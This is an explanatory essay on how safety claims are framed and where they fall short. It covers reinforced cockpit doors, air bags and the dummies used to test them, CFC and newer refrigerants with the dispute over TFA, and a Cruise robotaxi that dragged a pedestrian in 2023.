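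The FAA approved the rule in 2023 and meant it to apply to aircraft built after 25 August 2025. Airlines for America, a trade association, asked for two more years, arguing that existing procedures had proved effective and that the FAA hadn't yet certified a barrier. The agency granted one year. *ALPA urges FAA to require secondary cockpit barrier retrofits* (Kirby, 2026) reported on 25 August 2026 that the exemption ended that day, but Infobae, citing CNN, says most exemptions had expired on 31 July.

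The rule covers only new aircraft in passenger service with American airlines. Airways reports that it excludes all-cargo flights and doesn't require airlines to alter older aircraft. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union, wants the FAA to require barriers on older aircraft too. The union expects more than 150 new aircraft with barriers to join American fleets by the end of 2026, but thousands of older ones still have none.

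A secondary barrier would not have prevented the crash of flight 9525. The BEA reached this conclusion about a similar panel, which one airline used to close off the front of the cabin while a pilot went to the lavatory. The cockpit door could stay unlocked behind the panel, but the pilot inside could still lock it. A secondary barrier could still reduce the risk that the two-person rule adds, by protecting the open door while a pilot and an attendant change places.

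### Whether the door is worth having

The crashes of flights 9525 and 470 killed 183 people. The door caused at most that many deaths, and probably fewer, because a pilot who gets back into the cockpit may still fail to save the aircraft. In 1999, before airlines had reinforced doors, the captain of an EgyptAir Boeing 767 returned to find the aircraft diving towards the Atlantic. He asked the relief co-pilot to help him pull the nose up, but the co-pilot kept pushing it down, and all 217 people on board died.

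The British Airways jumbo jet that stalled in 2000, however, was carrying 398 people. If reinforced doors have prevented even one crash of that size, they have saved more than twice as many people as died in the two lockouts. A repeat of the 2001 attacks could kill many more, including people on the ground.

Nobody knows how many attacks the doors have prevented. Hijackers deterred by the doors leave no record, and airport screening and passengers who now fight back also account for part of any decline in hijacking. The BEA ranked the threat from the cabin above the threat from pilots but estimated neither. Preventing just one large disaster since 2003 would be enough to justify the doors in lives saved, so the BEA's judgement seems reasonable.

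## Air bags and the people they were tested for

The first air bags helped some people and endangered others, unlike a reinforced cockpit door, which protects everyone on board from one danger but exposes them all to another. A bag that would have cushioned a man could kill a small child in the same seat and the same crash. American regulators had required carmakers to show that their cars protected a man of average size, but for years they did not require tests with a smaller dummy.

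### From impact to deflation

A frontal crash involves two collisions. The car hits another vehicle or a tree, and then its occupants, who are still moving at up to the car's earlier speed, hit the steering wheel, dashboard or windscreen. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency, explains how an air bag softens the second collision:

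1. *Sensing.* A sensor measures how abruptly the car is slowing down. If the crash is severe enough, a control unit triggers the bag.
2. *Inflation.* A device called an inflator pumps gas into the bag, which bursts through its cover and unfolds towards the occupant.
3. *Contact.* The occupant moves forward into the full bag. If it holds too little gas, a heavy person can press right through it and hit the steering wheel.
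4. *Deflation.* Gas escapes through vents or tiny holes in the fabric, so the occupant sinks into the bag and slows down gradually.

A longer stopping distance means a gentler stop. Suppose the car has already stopped and an unbelted occupant is still moving at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second. Someone who slows evenly from speed v over a distance d decelerates at v²/2d. Over 10 centimetres, that is about 90 times the acceleration of gravity, and over 30 centimetres it is about 30 times. The American standard limited the deceleration of a dummy's chest to 60 times the acceleration of gravity. The bag therefore has to inflate extremely fast, so that it is full before the occupant reaches it.

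The bag pushes hardest when it starts to inflate. It can injure someone close to it as it breaks out of its cover, or a moment later, when it has wrapped around the person and springs into its full shape. The danger is greatest in the first two or three inches of the bag's path, according to the NHTSA study *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006).

A rear-facing infant seat in the front of the car keeps the baby's head in or near this zone all the time. An older child without a belt slides into it when the driver brakes before the crash. Short drivers pull their seats forward to reach the pedals. NHTSA thought very small women were probably the largest group of drivers who might be unable to sit at a safe distance even with a belt on, and that their size might also make their injuries worse. It advised drivers to keep at least ten inches between the breastbone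 and the air bag cover.

NHTSA stressed that what all the victims had in common was being very close to the air bag, not their age, sex or size. This suggests that the conditions of the safety claim had changed, and not only the person. A tall man slumped over the wheel is also in danger from the bag, while a child in the back seat is not. But who a person is and where they sit are hard to separate when some people can't help sitting close.

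### The average man at 30 mph

Only 14% of American drivers wore a seat belt in 1983, according to *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags* (Kahane, 1996). The Department of Transportation therefore decided in 1984 that cars must protect people in the front seats without requiring them to do anything. Carmakers could use air bags or automatic seat belts. They had to put dummies the size of an average man in the front seats, crash the car into a rigid barrier at 30 mph, and keep the forces on the dummies within set limits. Cars with air bags had to pass once with the dummies belted and once with them unbelted. Congress later required air bags in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

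In the unbelted test, the bag had to stop a grown man's body almost by itself. Kahane explains that the bag had to fill quickly with enough gas to cushion a large person, so some designs had high initial pressure and speed.

NHTSA points out that the standard prescribed results and left the design open. Carmakers could have used inflators with two levels of force, or sensors that turned the bag off for a child. One of the agency's contractors had built and tested two-stage inflators by 1981, but carmakers generally didn't begin introducing such technologies until the late 1990s.

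This defence is correct but incomplete. The standard didn't require a bag that could kill a child, but a car with such a bag could pass, and a carmaker got no credit in the test for spending money on a gentler one. Regulators recognized the hazard but didn't include it in the test. Science Serving Society, the website of the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, a critic of air bag policy, mentions a 1972 engineering paper on air bags and the out-of-position child. The Department discussed the risk in 1977, and admitted in 1984 that it couldn't be certain air bags would "never cause injury or death to a child".

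### Lives saved and children killed

By November 1996, NHTSA estimated that air bags had saved 1,664 people. It had also identified 31 crashes in which a passenger bag killed a child, and the deaths of 19 drivers and one adult passenger from air bags. By April 2000, confirmed deaths had risen to 158, including 92 children, while the estimate of lives saved had reached 5,303. Kahane later put the number of drivers and adult and teenage passengers saved by the end of 2004 at 16,905, and the number of people killed by the end of 2005 at 264.

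About 64 people survived for each one the bags killed, so air bags look like an enormous success if one counts everybody together. Kahane's breakdown by age gives a different picture. It covers people who died in frontal crashes from 1990 to 2003 in seats with the original, more forceful bags:

| Occupant | All deaths in frontal crashes | Deaths the bag caused in survivable crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
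| Infant under 1 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| Child of 1–5 | 158 | 80 | 51% |
| Child of 6–10 | 117 | 37 | 32% |
| Child of 11–12 | 34 | 2 | 6% |
| Passenger of 13 or over | 3,899 | 9 | 0.2% |
| Driver | 29,361 | 78 | 0.3% |

Air bags caused 146 of the 351 child deaths. If air bags saved no children in other crashes, 205 children would have died without them, so air bags increased deaths by about 71%. If they did save some, the increase was smaller. Evans's site gives average increases in risk of 84% for unbelted children and 31% for belted ones.

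Kahane estimated in 1996 that air bags reduced a car driver's overall risk of death by 11%, with a margin of error from 7% to 15%. For front passengers aged 13 or older, he estimated a reduction of a little over 13%. His preliminary figures for children showed a higher risk with air bags, but they varied too much between methods for him to settle on a number.

### How the estimates work

A database of fatal crashes doesn't show how many people survived because of an air bag, since it leaves out crashes in which nobody died. Kahane got around this by comparing the driver and front passenger in the same car. Millions of American cars had an air bag only for the driver, so whether the passenger died served as a measure of how severe the crash was.

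Suppose that in cars without air bags, 500 drivers and 500 front passengers died. In similar cars with a bag for the driver only, 445 drivers and 500 passengers died. (The figures are invented.) The estimated reduction in the driver's risk is

**1 − (445/500) / (500/500) = 0.11**

or 11%. Kahane's other method compares deaths in frontal crashes with deaths in other crashes, on the assumption that air bags mainly help in frontal ones. He averaged the two results. Both methods can mislead if cars with air bags differ from the others in some further way that affects one seat or one type of crash more.

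The number of lives saved follows from the reduction in risk. Kahane had records of 7,933 drivers who had died in cars with air bags. If the bags cut the risk by 11%, those deaths were 89% of what they would otherwise have been, so the bags had saved

**7,933 × 0.11/0.89 ≈ 980**

drivers. Nobody can say which 980. The deaths that air bags caused, by contrast, come from investigations of individual crashes. NHTSA's investigators count a death only if the person could have survived without the bag and the car's speed changed by less than 25 mph. The count therefore leaves out anyone whom a bag killed in a faster crash. The 11% is a net figure, because the drivers killed by air bags are among the deaths in the comparison.

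### Weaker bags, then smaller dummies

NHTSA first urged parents to put children in the back seat, and from March 1997 it let carmakers replace the unbelted barrier test with an easier one. In this *sled test*, the car sits on rails and a machine accelerates it backwards, which throws the dummies forward relative to the car without a crash. The car changes speed much more gradually than in a barrier crash. NHTSA thought the test was about as severe as a barrier crash at 22 mph.

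Carmakers used this leeway to weaken their bags by removing some of the propellant or gas. In cars that switched to the new test, the pressure in the driver's bag rose 24% more slowly on average and peaked 13% lower. Some makers also changed how they folded the bag or moved it further from the occupant.

Kahane compared the new bags with the old ones over the same years, 1998 to 2003, so that the growing habit of putting children in the back seat couldn't account for the difference. The old bags killed 75 children in low-speed crashes, or about 350 per billion vehicle-years, while the new ones killed 15, or about 62 per billion. The rate fell by 83%, compared with the 44% NHTSA had predicted. The risk of a child in the front seat dying from any cause in a frontal crash fell by 45%.

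NHTSA had also feared that up to 16% more unbelted adults might die. Kahane found no significant change for adults, belted or unbelted. The weaker bags thus removed most of the risk that air bags themselves had created, without measurably reducing protection for adults. This suggests that the original bags had been more forceful than most adults needed. But the sled test still used a dummy the size of an average man, so a carmaker could pass it without making the bag safe for a child.

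The 2000 rule changed this by adding dummies of a one-year-old, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman. The small woman is a *5th percentile* dummy, which means only about 5% of women are smaller. For each child age, a carmaker can either have the passenger bag switch off when a child is there or make it inflate gently. To test gentle inflation for the two older ages, engineers put the child dummy against the dashboard and set the bag off. On the driver's side, they lean the small-woman dummy against the steering wheel. Carmakers met the rule with weight sensors, two-stage inflators and other measures, and all new cars had to comply by September 2006.

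The rule also brought back the unbelted barrier test, now with both adult dummies. Several safety and consumer groups wanted to keep the speed at 30 mph, while carmakers and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, wanted 25 mph, at which an occupant has about 31% less kinetic energy. In NHTSA's worst case, bags designed for the 30 mph test would save 229 or 394 more lives, depending on the method, but cause 1,345 more serious injuries. NHTSA chose 25 mph as an interim limit because it thought a large loss of protection unlikely and wanted to favour the people whom air bags had endangered most, a trade-off it could hardly have assessed with only one dummy.

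### The dispute over female dummies

The American standard represents small women with a Hybrid III dummy, from the same family as the dummy that represents the average man. EcoloAuto's *Techno décryptée — THOR-05F* describes it as a shrunken male dummy with a chest added. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy* (2025) revised its chest jacket and spine but kept it in use.

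That dummy's intended successor, the THOR-05F, has a female pelvis, a flexible spine and more than 150 sensors. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) dates the first prototypes to 2015–2018. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced the release of the design, which lets carmakers buy and experiment with the dummy. An NHTSA press release calls the dummy "approved", but carmakers don't yet have to use it. NHTSA's report to Congress, *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), lists the injury limits and seating instructions as unfinished. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* gives 2027 or 2028 as the earliest expected date for using the dummy in new-car safety tests.

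The delay's effect on women depends on the type of harm. In similar crashes, women in the front seats of cars up to model year 2009 were 18.3% more likely to die than men. The difference was 6.3% for model years 2010–2020 and, according to the press release, 2.9% for 2015–2020. But NHTSA still puts women's risk of moderate or worse injuries in frontal crashes 46% higher than men's, and their risk of foot and ankle injuries 128% higher. Height had no significant association with 86% of the injuries studied, so a scaled-down male dummy is unlikely to reproduce everything that matters about a woman's body in a crash.

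Astrid Linder, a Swedish researcher whose team developed a dummy of an average woman, objects that the THOR-05F doesn't represent the female population either. A whiplash study supports her. Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, put average-sized male and female dummies in seats from a Saab and an Audi that had protected men and women unequally in real crashes. The two dummies moved noticeably differently in rear impacts at 16 km/h, and Svensson concludes that tests with one sex can't show how the other will respond. The experiment covered only two seats, but that is enough to show that a dummy of an average man can be a poor substitute for one of an average woman.

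The small female dummy is still the right one for testing a driver's air bag at close range, because small women are among the people most likely to sit close to it. It is a poor choice for testing protection against whiplash, which is common among people of ordinary size. Tests with a small female dummy and an average male dummy would cover the women in between only if risk changed steadily with size and sex made no other difference. NHTSA is collecting data on whether it also needs an average female dummy.

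### The early requirement as a safety claim

In the five-part form, the unbelted test of the 1980s supported roughly this claim:

**The front-seat restraint is safe for an unbelted man of average size, seated well back from the air bag, against hitting the car's interior in a frontal crash into a rigid barrier at up to 30 mph, with the forces on his body within the standard's limits.**

Naming the man makes it obvious that the test provided no evidence about a child. It also shows that the hazard was hitting the car, so injury from the bag itself needed another claim. ISO/IEC's guide asks standards committees to consider vulnerable consumers such as children, and a committee that did so here might have written:

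**The passenger air bag is safe for an unbelted three-year-old leaning against the dashboard, against injury from the bag itself in a low-speed crash, with the forces on the child's body within limits set for that age.**

A bag that stays folded meets this claim but would not protect the unbelted man. Carmakers could meet both claims only with a bag gentle enough for the child but strong enough for the man, or one that responds differently to each.

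## Refrigerants: safe to breathe, harmful to the ozone layer

The inventors of chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants (CFCs) wanted a gas that would neither poison people nor catch fire in their kitchens, and they found one. But CFCs turned out to destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where it shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. The inventors had no warning of this hazard, whereas American regulators knew that an air bag might hurt a child long before they required a test for it.

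### A gas that neither poisoned nor burned

A refrigerator cools food by evaporating a fluid inside the cabinet and condensing it outside. The fluid travels in closed pipes, which sometimes leak. In the late 1920s the fluid was often ammonia, methyl chloride or sulfur dioxide, according to Edelmann in *The Life and Legacy of Thomas Midgley Jr*. *Refrigerant Safety* (1994), an article in the journal of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and refrigeration engineers, reports that nearly all early refrigerants were flammable, toxic or both, and that accidents were common.

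General Motors, which then owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked its chemist Thomas Midgley to find a better refrigerant. Charles Kettering, the company's head of research, recalled in a radio talk, *Twice in a Lifetime*, that the new gas had to be nonflammable, non-toxic and non-irritating, and that it should not be expensive. Apart from the price, every requirement concerned a danger to people near the machine.

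Midgley and two colleagues decided to try compounds of carbon and fluorine. Within three days they had made dichlorodifluoromethane (CCl₂F₂), which engineers call CFC-12 or R-12. A guinea pig breathed it without ill effect, but when the team repeated the test with another batch, the animal died. The second batch contained phosgene, a poison gas, because one ingredient was damp. Four of the five available bottles of that ingredient contained water, and the team had happened to use the dry one first.

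At a meeting of the American Chemical Society in April 1930, Midgley inhaled some CFC-12 and blew out a candle with it, showing the audience that the gas neither poisoned him nor burned.

More careful tests addressed the same two hazards. In *Toxicity Of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*, Sayers (1930) of the US Bureau of Mines noted that the public might soon breathe vapours of an organic fluorine compound for the first time. He explained that health and explosion hazards had received "primary attention" because the new refrigerant was meant to reduce them. Underwriters' Laboratories, a product-testing organization, put groups of 12 guinea pigs in chambers with different concentrations of a gas. It removed three animals from each group after five minutes, three after 30 minutes, three after one hour and three after two hours, then watched or dissected them over the next two to ten days. According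 to *Fluorocarbon Toxicity*, the early tests imitated the brief exposure that a householder, a repairman or a fire fighter might face.

In the five-part form, the tests supported roughly this claim:

**A refrigerator containing CFC-12 is safe for the people near it, against poisoning and fire, when the gas leaks into a room, with no lasting injury at the concentrations a leak is likely to produce.**

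Later evidence confirmed that CFC-12 has low toxicity. *Refrigerant Safety* reports that a four-hour exposure kills half of rats at 2,000 parts per million for ammonia and 760,000 for CFC-12, or about three-quarters of the air. Drug companies used CFC-12 to propel medicine from inhalers. However, a concentration of 5% can make a dog's heart dangerously sensitive to adrenaline, and Midgley's demonstration would break today's handling rules. CFC-12 was still far safer in a kitchen than the sulfur dioxide it replaced.

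### How CFCs reached the stratosphere

General Motors and the chemical company Du Pont formed a joint company to make CFC-12. Salem Press says production began in December 1930 under the name Freon. During the Second World War, according to a memoir of Midgley from the National Academy of Sciences, spraying insect repellent had such priority that the gases were generally unavailable for refrigerators. Spray cans later became a large consumer market, and they release all their gas within months, whereas a refrigerator may hold its gas for decades. By 1963, annual sales of CFC-12 and four related gases had reached 372 million pounds.

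CFC-12 doesn't burn, corrode metal pipes or react with lung tissue, and the same inertness keeps it from reacting with much outdoors. It hardly dissolves in rain, and the sunlight that reaches the ground lacks the wavelengths that would break it up. The gas therefore accumulates in the lower atmosphere and slowly mixes upwards.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens next:

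1. At a height of about 20 to 40 kilometres, CFC-12 meets ultraviolet light with wavelengths around 200 nanometres, which ozone and oxygen block from reaching lower altitudes. The light splits off a chlorine atom: **CCl₂F₂ + light → CClF₂ + Cl**.
2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen: **Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂**.
3. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine: **ClO + O → Cl + O₂**.

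Adding the last two reactions together gives

**O₃ + O → 2 O₂**

Chlorine doesn't appear in the sum because it comes out of the cycle unchanged, so the same atom can go on to destroy thousands more ozone molecules. It stops for a while if it reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride (HCl), but another reaction can release it. The destruction ends only when the chlorine drifts down to the lower atmosphere, where rain can remove it.

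Molina and Rowland estimated that CFC-12 and its close relative CFC-11 would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. If factories release an amount E each year and the average molecule lasts τ years, the amount in the air, N, stops growing when losses equal releases:

**N = E × τ**

In the early 1970s the air held about five years' worth of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) production. Even if production stopped growing, the total would rise to between 40 and 150 years' worth, or 8 to 30 times as much. Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper gave the range as 10 to 30 times. Stopping production would lower the total only slowly. If a gas has a lifetime of 100 years, about 37% (e⁻¹) of it remains a century after the last release. Opening a window soon ends the danger from an ammonia leak, but there is no similar way to clear CFCs from the stratosphere.

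### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

Molina and Rowland had predicted a loss of ozone, not observed one. They acknowledged that their result depended on uncertain figures for how fast air mixes upwards. They also warned that if people waited for a visible effect before acting, the effect would probably keep growing for some time, because CFCs already released would still be rising.

In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Molina and Rowland had not predicted this ozone hole in 1974. They had considered only reactions between gases, and had noted that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles. Researchers later found that icy clouds over the pole provide surfaces on which hydrogen chloride and other relatively harmless compounds turn back into reactive chlorine.

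Governments adopted a convention on the ozone layer in 1985, and in September 1987 they agreed on the Montreal Protocol to control CFC emissions (Rowland 1987, *This Week's Citation Classic*). The protocol first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments changed this to a phase-out.

### ASHRAE's safety classes

The refrigeration industry still classifies refrigerants by the hazards that concerned Midgley. ASHRAE's Standard 34 gives each one a letter for toxicity and a number for flammability. "A" means lower toxicity and "B" means higher, with the dividing line at a worker exposure limit of 400 parts per million. The number "1" means that a flame doesn't spread through the gas in the standard test, "2" means lower flammability and "3" means higher. ASHRAE later added "2L" for gases that burn very slowly. The international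 equivalent, ISO's *Refrigerants* (2012), also bases its safety classes on toxicity and flammability data.

CFC-12 is in A1, the best class, because the classification does not cover effects on ozone or climate. The table adds a measure of each. Ozone depletion potential compares the ozone damage from a kilogram of a gas with that from a kilogram of CFC-11. Global warming potential compares the warming from a kilogram of a gas over 100 years with that from a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

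| Refrigerant | Toxicity | Flammability | Ozone depletion potential | Global warming potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Lower (A) | No flame spread (1) | 1 | 10,900 |
| HFC-134a | Lower (A) | No flame spread (1) | 0 | 1,430 |
| R-32 | Lower (A) | Burns slowly (2L) | 0 | 675 |
| Propane | Lower (A) | Higher (3) | 0 | Under 5 |
| Ammonia | Higher (B) | Burns slowly (2L) | 0 | 0 |

The classes for the first two gases come from *Refrigerant Safety*, and the others come from a chart by Bacharach, a leak-detector maker. The ozone figure for CFC-12 and the warming figures for the first three gases come from the amended Montreal Protocol. The treaty doesn't cover propane or ammonia, and their warming figures are the rounded values that engineers commonly use.

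No refrigerant in the table is best in every column. Carbon dioxide would come close, since it is in class A1, doesn't harm ozone and has a warming potential of 1 by definition. But it needs very high pressure, a hazard the table doesn't cover. *Refrigerant Safety* lists more than a dozen qualities of an ideal refrigerant, including moderate pressure and harmless decomposition products, and says nobody is likely to discover a refrigerant that has them all.

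Chemistry explains part of the trade-off. Hydrogen atoms make a carbon-based refrigerant easier to burn, but they also let natural radicals in the lower atmosphere react with it, so it tends to break down sooner. CFC-12 has no hydrogen, which helps to explain why it doesn't burn and why it survives long enough to reach the stratosphere.

Standard 34 can reasonably leave out the ozone layer, since an engineer deciding how much refrigerant to allow in a school's air conditioner needs to know what a leak would do to the pupils. But the name "safety classification" doesn't specify whose safety it means. AHRI's *Chemical, Physical, and Environmental Properties of A2L Refrigerants* (2023), a guide from an American trade association, avoids this problem by listing ozone depletion and warming under "environmental properties", separately from "safety and health".

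### Hydrofluorocarbons and the return of fire

Calm's *Refrigerant transitions…again* divides the history of refrigerants into four generations by what people wanted from them. Until the 1930s, engineers used whatever worked. They then looked for safety and durability. From the 1990s they looked for gases that spared the ozone layer, and from about 2012 for gases that caused less warming.

The third generation relied heavily on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), such as HFC-134a in car air conditioners. They contain no chlorine, so they can't drive the cycle that destroys ozone, but many are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to cut HFCs by more than 80% over about three decades. The ozone treaty now covers HFCs because its phase-out of ozone-depleting refrigerants had created a market for them.

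HFC-134a was still a considerable improvement over CFC-12. Its warming potential is about an eighth as high, and its effect on ozone is negligible.

The next step brought back some of the danger that Midgley had removed. American homes used to have air conditioners with non-flammable refrigerants such as R-410A, but the industry is now moving to R-32 and a blend called R-454B, both in class A2L, as MACCA's *New terminology is used with mildly flammable refrigerant* explains to contractors. R-410A is half R-32 and half HFC-125, which has a warming potential of 3,500. Its own potential is the average:

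**(675 + 3,500) / 2 ≈ 2,088**

Pure R-32 therefore causes about two-thirds less warming per kilogram but carries a small risk of fire. ASHRAE attributes the use of A2L refrigerants to the need for lower warming potential, and has revised its standards to cover a wider range of refrigerants. Engineers recognized the fire risk, unlike the ozone problem, before they put the gases into houses. They can limit the amount of refrigerant, install leak sensors and keep ignition sources away.

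### The dispute over trifluoroacetic acid

Carmakers replaced HFC-134a with HFO-1234yf, which breaks down within weeks and so hardly warms the climate. One of its breakdown products is trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which rain washes out of the air. TFA is extremely persistent and belongs to the PFAS, a large family of fluorinated substances called "forever chemicals". The European Commission's *PFAS pollution* explains that all PFAS contain carbon-fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in organic chemistry.

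HFC-134a also forms TFA, so the effect of the switch depends on how much each gas produces. Technology Networks' *“Climate-Friendly” Car Refrigerant Linked to Rising PFAS Pollution in Europe* describes a study led by Rayne Holland at the University of Bristol, which simulated both gases in an atmospheric model. Global emissions of HFC-134a are still about 22 times higher than those of the newer gas, but the newer gas may already produce up to three-quarters as much TFA worldwide. That would be roughly 16 times as much per tonne emitted (0.75 × 22). In the model, the newer gas deposits up to 3.6 times as much TFA on the ground as HFC-134a does in parts of Europe.

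The global estimate of three-quarters assumes that HFC-134a produces little TFA when it breaks down. Scientists don't know the yield precisely, and a higher one would make the newer gas's share smaller. The European figure is more reliable because it holds even under assumptions that maximize TFA from HFC-134a.

In June 2026 the risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) backed classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction (category 1B), very persistent and very mobile, according to National Law Review's *Latest Updates on Per- and Polyfluorinated Substances (PFAS)* (2026). The European Commission makes the final decision. This classification would mean that TFA can cause harm at some dose, not that the amounts now in drinking water are harmful. Its persistence is still a concern because the dose can keep rising as long as emissions continue.

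ECHA has also assessed a proposal by five European countries to restrict PFAS as a group. According to another article in the National Law Review, the proposal covers any substance with a carbon atom that is bonded to three fluorine atoms, or to two within a chain, and to no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. HFC-134a (CF₃CH₂F) and HFO-1234yf (CF₃CF=CH₂) both have such an atom. R-32 (CH₂F₂) doesn't, because its only carbon is also bonded to hydrogen. R-454B is a mixture of R-32 and HFO-1234yf, so the proposal would cover one of its ingredients. It wouldn't cover CFC-12, because that molecule's carbon is bonded to chlorine.

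On 19 November 2026, ECHA's committee for socio-economic analysis supported a ban with exceptions for particular uses. Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) points out that the list of exceptions is not yet final and that member states will vote on a text the Commission has yet to draft.

Refrigerants are among the contested uses. CDX reported that a study for the European Parliament recommended leaving fluorinated gases out of the restriction. In a statement carried in Europa Press' *Chemours respalda ampliar el plazo de transición de los refrigerantes fluorados* (2026), the chemical company Chemours supported carmakers' request for a transition period beyond 2040. Industry also objects to "double regulation", since the EU already limits fluorinated gases to protect the climate. Environmental groups reply with a study they commissioned from the consultancy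 Öko-Recherche, which found that existing law still allows the use of up to 40,000 tonnes of PFAS gases a year, according to the European Environmental Bureau's *Overlap is not duplication*.

Both sides have a stake in the result, but the charge of double regulation is weak. Two laws can cover the same gas without duplicating each other if they address different hazards. HFO-1234yf causes hardly any warming, so a climate limit does little to restrict it and may even encourage companies to adopt it. The industry's argument about cost and timing is better, because a company that has just replaced its equipment to protect the climate may have to replace it again. The alternatives also bring back familiar dangers, since propane burns readily and ammonia is toxic.

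### Could anyone have named the hazard in 1930?

Scientists knew by 1930 that a layer of ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, and that year the mathematician Sydney Chapman published a theory of how sunlight creates and destroys ozone. Midgley's contemporaries could therefore have named the ozone layer as an asset to protect. But they didn't know about the chlorine cycle, had no instrument that could detect a few CFC molecules among a hundred billion others, and had no reason to expect that factories would one day make hundreds of thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year. They would have needed remarkable foresight to write "must not deplete ozone" into the specification.

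The developers of CFCs could have asked the simpler question of where the gas goes after it leaks. They knew it was volatile and barely reacted with anything, so they might have guessed it would accumulate in the air. Molina and Rowland began with this question four decades later. In 1930, though, people would probably have found the answer reassuring, because accumulation isn't harmful in itself. Even in the early 1970s, scientists thought CFCs might be useful as inert tracers for following air movement.

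The question became more pressing as production grew, and by the 1960s it would have been reasonable to fund research into it. But nobody recognized the hazard until 1974, so before then CFC-12 could count as safe under clause 4 of the ISO/IEC guide, just as the toy with poisonous paint could.

Those who chose HFO-1234yf can't use the excuse that nobody had thought to ask what the gas would turn into. *Refrigerant Safety* included harmless decomposition products among the qualities of an ideal refrigerant in 1994, more than twenty years before the gas was in almost all new cars. Those who chose it may have judged that the amounts of TFA would be too small to matter.

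## The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, and how to write a safety requirement

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped briefly, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). The taxi belonged to Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors. Pulling over protects other people from a car stopped in traffic, but it was a hazard to the woman underneath. Unlike the inventors of CFCs, Cruise's engineers had recognized the hazard, and they had programmed the car to stay still after some collisions. It pulled over because its software misjudged the type of collision.

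### The crash

Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University merged their timelines and drew his own lessons for engineers.

The empty taxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars set off when the light turned green. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. In the 2.6 seconds she took to cross the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be out of the way before it arrived. Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking, threw her into the taxi's path, and later left the scene.

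The table gives the times in seconds from the moment the taxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph; the taxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, when the taxi is 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The taxi, now at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
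| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again, and reaches 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault in the wheels' rotation and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest with a rear wheel on her legs |

She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have, since even drivers who expect a hazard typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react. Koopman cites Exponent's own calculation that the taxi would have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane. He adds that it could have slowed down much earlier, and may have broken a California traffic rule by accelerating towards someone in a crosswalk. They disagree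 partly about the standard of comparison. A computer that reacts no faster than a person might be acceptable, but Koopman notes that the industry promotes its cars as having superhuman reactions.

They agree about the second movement. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

### What the software concluded

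The response of Cruise's software to a collision depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car either made an emergency stop and stayed there, or made an "outermost lane stop", which meant moving to the edge of the road.

The software located the impact using its record of where nearby objects had been just before the collision. The woman was so close to the car at that point that its laser scanners detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, classified the collision as a side impact, and responded by pulling over.

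The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have had nowhere further to pull over. But someone had mislabelled the edge of that lane in the car's map, so the software didn't accept the position as a stopping place. Exponent identified the side-impact judgement as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the wrong judgement.

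When choosing a response, the software treated everything the car hit, except vehicles and other large objects, as a vulnerable road user. It was therefore already following the rules for hitting a person, which allowed the car to move if the person was at its side. The choice did not result from a failure to recognize the woman as a person.

The car's fault-detection system ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body kept one wheel from turning in step with the others, which the software registered as a loss of driving ability, so it stopped the car. Engineers had designed this response for faults in the car itself. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

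### The reason for pulling over

After a problem, an automated car should reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. The term comes from a standard by SAE International, an engineering association. As Koopman explains, it means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but the remaining risk need not be minimal, despite the name.

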